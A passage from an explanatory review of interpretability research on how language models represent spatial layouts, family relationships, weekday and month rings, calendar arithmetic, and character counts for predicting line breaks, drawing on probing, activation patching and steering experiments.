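Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simple two-layer model that has only node vectors and cannot store a lookup table. They found that minimizing the usual prediction loss favours these leading eigenvectors, even without a limit on dimensions or a penalty on large weights. The model's maps were cleaner than those of transformers. But the researchers have no equivalent explanation for deep networks, which can learn either a lookup table or a map and mostly learn the map.

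Karkada and colleagues derive the shape of the months from models that have to factorize a table of word statistics. Large language models end up with similar shapes, but the co-occurrence theory also doesn't explain why a network that could memorize the table would factorize it instead.

### Scenes described in the prompt

The maps discussed so far are in the model's weights. A prompt can also describe a layout the model has never encountered, such as a table with a cup above it and a book to the cup's left. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model such descriptions, built from 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

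Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but this is a weak result because the prompt states the relation in words. The geometry is more informative. If the model has a spatial layout, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite, and the direction for "above and to the right" should be the sum of the directions for its two parts. In the full activation space at layer 24, the sum was on average 67 degrees away from the direction for the combined relation. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be about 90 degrees apart, so the match was better than chance but loose. After Tehenan and colleagues projected everything onto three principal components, the angle was 6 degrees, so much of the close match depends on discarding the other dimensions.

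They also added one of these directions to the activations just before the model answered where an object was. The answer changed to the intended relation in 74.3% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The added direction might move the object in an internal layout, or it might only make one word more likely. A question whose answer depends on the layout but doesn't name the direction could distinguish these possibilities.

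A model can also form a layout from routes in its prompt, as in the word grid that Park and colleagues obtained from a long random walk. The follow-up study found that models have difficulty using such layouts, which leaves open what they use instead.

### Links or coordinates

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models from three families in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave the models two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about one that follows from them. The relationships came from family trees, orderings such as age, interactions that activate or inhibit, and equivalences. None of the tasks involves movement through space, but the family trees and orderings have directions that a model could treat as coordinates. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably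 in most settings, even when the names were random strings of letters.

A model could store the information as coordinates, updating a running position as it reads, as a path integrator does. "Has daughter" would move the position down one generation, and "has mother" would move it up one. Or the model could store each relationship as a separate link and combine the links only when a question requires it.

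To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which puts Carol in Alice's own generation. They replaced the first prompt's activations for the final words, "has daughter Carol", with those from the second. If the transferred activations contained Carol's position, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. If they contained only her link to Beth, the model should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

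The models generally answered as if Carol were the granddaughter, so they relied mainly on links. The results were similar across models and tasks. In some conditions, mostly with family trees, the answers shifted towards those of the second prompt, so the activations also contained some information about the earlier relationship.

The models represented the structure of a family tree separately from the names in it. When Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another family, the model put Eve in Beth's place in the tree, as both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Information about names and information about roles were approximately additive. The difference between one person's activations in two roles could be used as a vector to swap the roles of two other people.

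This "cognitive map" is therefore closer to a graph than to a flat map with distances. Coordinates offer little advantage when a model has only two relationships to store. A long route with many crossings would be a harder test, because the number of links to combine grows with the distance between two places, while subtracting coordinates takes one step at any distance.

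## Weekday rings and character counts

The models that Qin, Cohen and Reddy tested could answer questions about three people by combining two links. Calendar questions seem better suited to geometry. If the seven days lie on a ring, "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day, and getting from Saturday to Monday needs no special rule. But word statistics alone can put the days on a ring, so a language model could have the ring without using it to calculate.

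### Rings found with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and found rings for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the group was active, which also set the ring's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

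The separability and mixture indices are relaxed versions of an exact definition. Rotate and shift a feature's coordinates in any way, then split them into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice makes the parts statistically independent,

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or if some choice divides the distribution into two groups that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. If no choice does either, the feature is irreducible. The coordinates of a ring can't be independent, because one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

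Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a score that combines the two indices. The three rings came 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers had already found the rings by eye and couldn't say why the search produced so few other interpretable features.

### Changing the starting day

To test whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts that combine each weekday with each delay from one to seven days ("Two days from Monday is"). Another 144 prompts combine each month with each delay from one to twelve months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as by guessing.

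For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear probe from the top five principal components to a circle, with day α at

(cos(360°α/7), sin(360°α/7)).

They then moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's position on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the original day could interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

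The model can therefore use the ring to identify the day a question starts from. But the experiment doesn't show that the model computes the answer by rotating around the ring, because later layers could convert the day into some other form before adding the delay.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February in later layers.

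The researchers first located where the model does the addition. For each variable, such as the starting month, they used training to look for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable result. For example, moving October from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, swaps of the starting month and the delay worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

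A ring for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence by itself, because the search for rings covered only the top five principal components and could have missed a smaller one. Stronger evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the answer's subspace from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. That figure includes answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. Questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum, though these would be the same point on a ring of twelve months.

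The transfer also worked in reverse, with activations from "6+8=" making the model answer "February" to a month question. Sometimes the model had the right sum but gave the wrong month. When it answered a month question incorrectly, the activations transferred from that question still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

Rotation does play a part in the addition, but on rings that suit decimal numbers. The model represents a number n by its angle on several circles, where 360n/T degrees is the angle on the circle with period T. Adding two numbers means adding their angles:

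| Period | 6 | 8 (August) | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504° = 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The first three circles determine the last digit, 4, and the circle with period 20 distinguishes 14 from 4. Feucht and colleagues also found periods of 50 and 100, but no periods of 7 or 12.

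Much of this computation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. They fall into groups by period, and within each group the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum. Silencing all 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among the 28.

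The model's mistakes fit this account too. With delays of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its errors were on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as "two months after December". On a ring, those questions would be no harder than the others. However, Feucht and colleagues don't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and they tested only one model, so Mistral could use a different method.

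These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. The calendar ring supplies the starting day or month at that word's token, and a second calendar ring represents the answer in late layers, but the addition in between uses neither ring.

### Training the circles directly

If the model uses the decimal circles for arithmetic, making them more regular might improve its accuracy. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,074 month questions with delays of up to 95 months. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 36.3% correctly. The researchers then trained a small set of additional weights to move the layer 18 activations for each month and delay towards evenly spaced points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. This training did not penalize wrong answers, but it raised accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training on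 the correct answers.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training the circles evidently changed something else that the later layers needed. These results support the decimal account, because the right circles were a useful training target, but they also show that the circles are only part of the computation.

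### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues studied a later stage of the same kind of calculation, at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output. They asked whether the shape of the activations matches the shape of the model's answers. Besides weekdays and months, they tested letters ("What is four letters after m?") and ages, which form open curves.

To give the answers a shape, they recorded the probability of each possible answer, plus one value for all other tokens. The distance between two such lists p and q is

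d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

where the square root applies to each probability. They then fitted a curve through the average lists, just as they had for the activations. For weekdays this also gave a ring, because the model put most of its probability on one day and most of the rest on neighbouring days.

As they moved the activations from one answer to another, they measured how far the model's outputs strayed from that curve. They also compared distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve:

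| Task | Straying, curved route | Straying, straight route | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are nearly isometric, meaning that distances on one are proportional to distances on the other. The correlations are weaker evidence about shape than they seem, because distance along a curve doesn't depend on how the curve bends. If the letters are about evenly spaced along each curve, the distance along it between any two letters is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, whatever the curve's shape.

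The reverse experiment, which starts from the outputs and searches for matching activations, doesn't have this weakness. The resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

The method also worked for layouts the model had learned from its prompt. On a 5 by 5 grid of unrelated words, moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. The mountain-car network gave similar results with images.

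Researchers need labelled examples to fit such a curve, and they have to know in advance whether it closes. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) propose a version that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed shape. They report that it reliably produces the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its intermediate outputs were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

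### What lies between two weekdays

A smooth curve through the seven weekday averages passes through many points that no prompt produced. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Spokes, Not a Ring* whether those points represent anything in the model. A point between Monday and Thursday, for example, might represent uncertainty about which of the two days is right.

The prompts were sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The frequency words had five levels, from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second to the reverse, with "sometimes" for both in the middle. Combining the five levels with all 21 pairs of weekdays, in both orders, and 32 endings gave 6,720 prompts. For each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's layer 28 activation at the final full stop was recorded and projected onto the plane of the ring.

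Gupta and colleagues found that when the model was uncertain between two weekdays, its activations formed two clusters, one in the direction of each day, and greater uncertainty moved them towards the centre of the ring. If uncertainty had instead moved the activation around the ring, an even split between Monday and Thursday would have put it halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Averaging the two days' vectors would have given the same angle, but closer to the centre. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest weekday stayed at about a fifth of a day. As the wording came to favour the other day, most activations switched to that day's direction and moved outwards again. Averaging across all the prompts would have produced a midpoint that few individual activations occupied.

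"Usually" and "sometimes" could describe a varying timetable rather than doubt about a single day, but five other sets of prompts, including some with odds and percentages, showed the same pattern. For adjacent days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly. The model may also represent uncertainty outside the plane of the ring, which this analysis would miss.

The space between weekdays on the ring might also represent time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" moves it slightly towards Wednesday. If the ring ran continuously through the week, each day would cover about 51 degrees, so midnight should be about 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with clock times, but the largest was 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar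 size.

They also had the model predict the hour at which something would happen on a given day. Moving the activation halfway to the next weekday changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early prompts, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday ring.

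In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, and some fell between the days. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. The surrounding text had mostly shifted the whole ring rather than moving individual days around it.

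When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday's activation around the ring in layer 2, later layers hardly responded near each day and responded sharply between days, so the output changed in steps. On the prompts Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering at layer 2 changed the output in steps, while steering at layer 28 changed it smoothly. The smooth change may therefore reflect how directly the last layers turn activations into probabilities.

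The days are still arranged in order around the ring, and that order still affects the answers. But the ring seems to consist of seven separate states with nothing between one day and the next, much as the ring of eight rooms has nothing between room 2 and room 3. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are especially likely to behave this way because there are only seven of them.

### Counting the characters in a line

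A character count that runs to 150 has much finer steps than the days of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, because its input is a list of token numbers that don't include the tokens' lengths. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 10, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

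The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover this curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strength indicates where the count lies between them. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve similarly.

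The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Removing its subspace substantially increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

### Why the curve bends

The model could store 150 counts by giving each its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. Although placing the counts along a straight line would take only one dimension, adjacent counts have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which removes much of the difference in length.

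A curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and separates them by direction. If the counts are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, adjacent counts are 0.042 apart. Suppose a second circle is added in two further dimensions, and the counts go around it five times. If both circles are shrunk so that each vector still has length 1, adjacent counts are 0.151 apart, 3.6 times as far, and the representation uses only four dimensions.

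The drawback is that counts 30 apart share a position on the second circle, so the distance between their points is 0.83, compared with 1.48 for counts 15 apart. The same effect explains why Haiku's probes have a second, weaker response to counts some distance from their own.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Bending also lets the model compare two counts. The token that ends a line carries a similar curve for that line's width. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, and the inner product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. If the count i and the width k were each a single number on a line, this score would be proportional to i × k. That product is 2,100 for 42 characters in a line of 50 and 6,000 for 60 characters in a line of 100, although the second line has far more room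 left.

If the count and the width are instead angles iθ and kθ on matching circles, the head can rotate one circle by a fixed offset ε. The score is then

cos((k − i − ε)θ),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes heads in Haiku that do this with the full curves. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

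Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier using such a boundary scored 0.91 on real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Todd and colleagues also tested their training method on line breaking. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to arrange its character counts on an ideal helix, again with no penalty for wrong predictions. The average error in the position of its line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training.

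### A running sum of lengths

The character count is a one-dimensional version of path integration. If the tokens since the last line break have lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the count is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. A given token adds the same number of characters wherever it appears, so it acts like a step whose length is known exactly. A line break resets the count to zero, which keeps old errors from carrying over, much as a landmark corrects a path integrator.

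Adding a given number of characters would be a fixed rotation on a curve made of circles like those above, so each token could have its own action map, as "clockwise" does in the ring of rooms. Haiku's attention heads use such a rotation to compare the count with the width, but the model doesn't seem to compute the count by applying one rotation per token. It estimates the total from scratch at every token, like the transformers that averaged a grid walker's moves. A recurrent network would instead add each token's length to its previous total.

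Several heads in the first layer compute the character count together. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs forms a curve. The estimate from five of these heads had an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. Probes on the finished representation were still typically off by about five characters.

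This method can fail in ways that simple addition wouldn't. In diffs, which record changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it instead of only to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly ones that occur in code, and they tended to draw more of these heads' attention.
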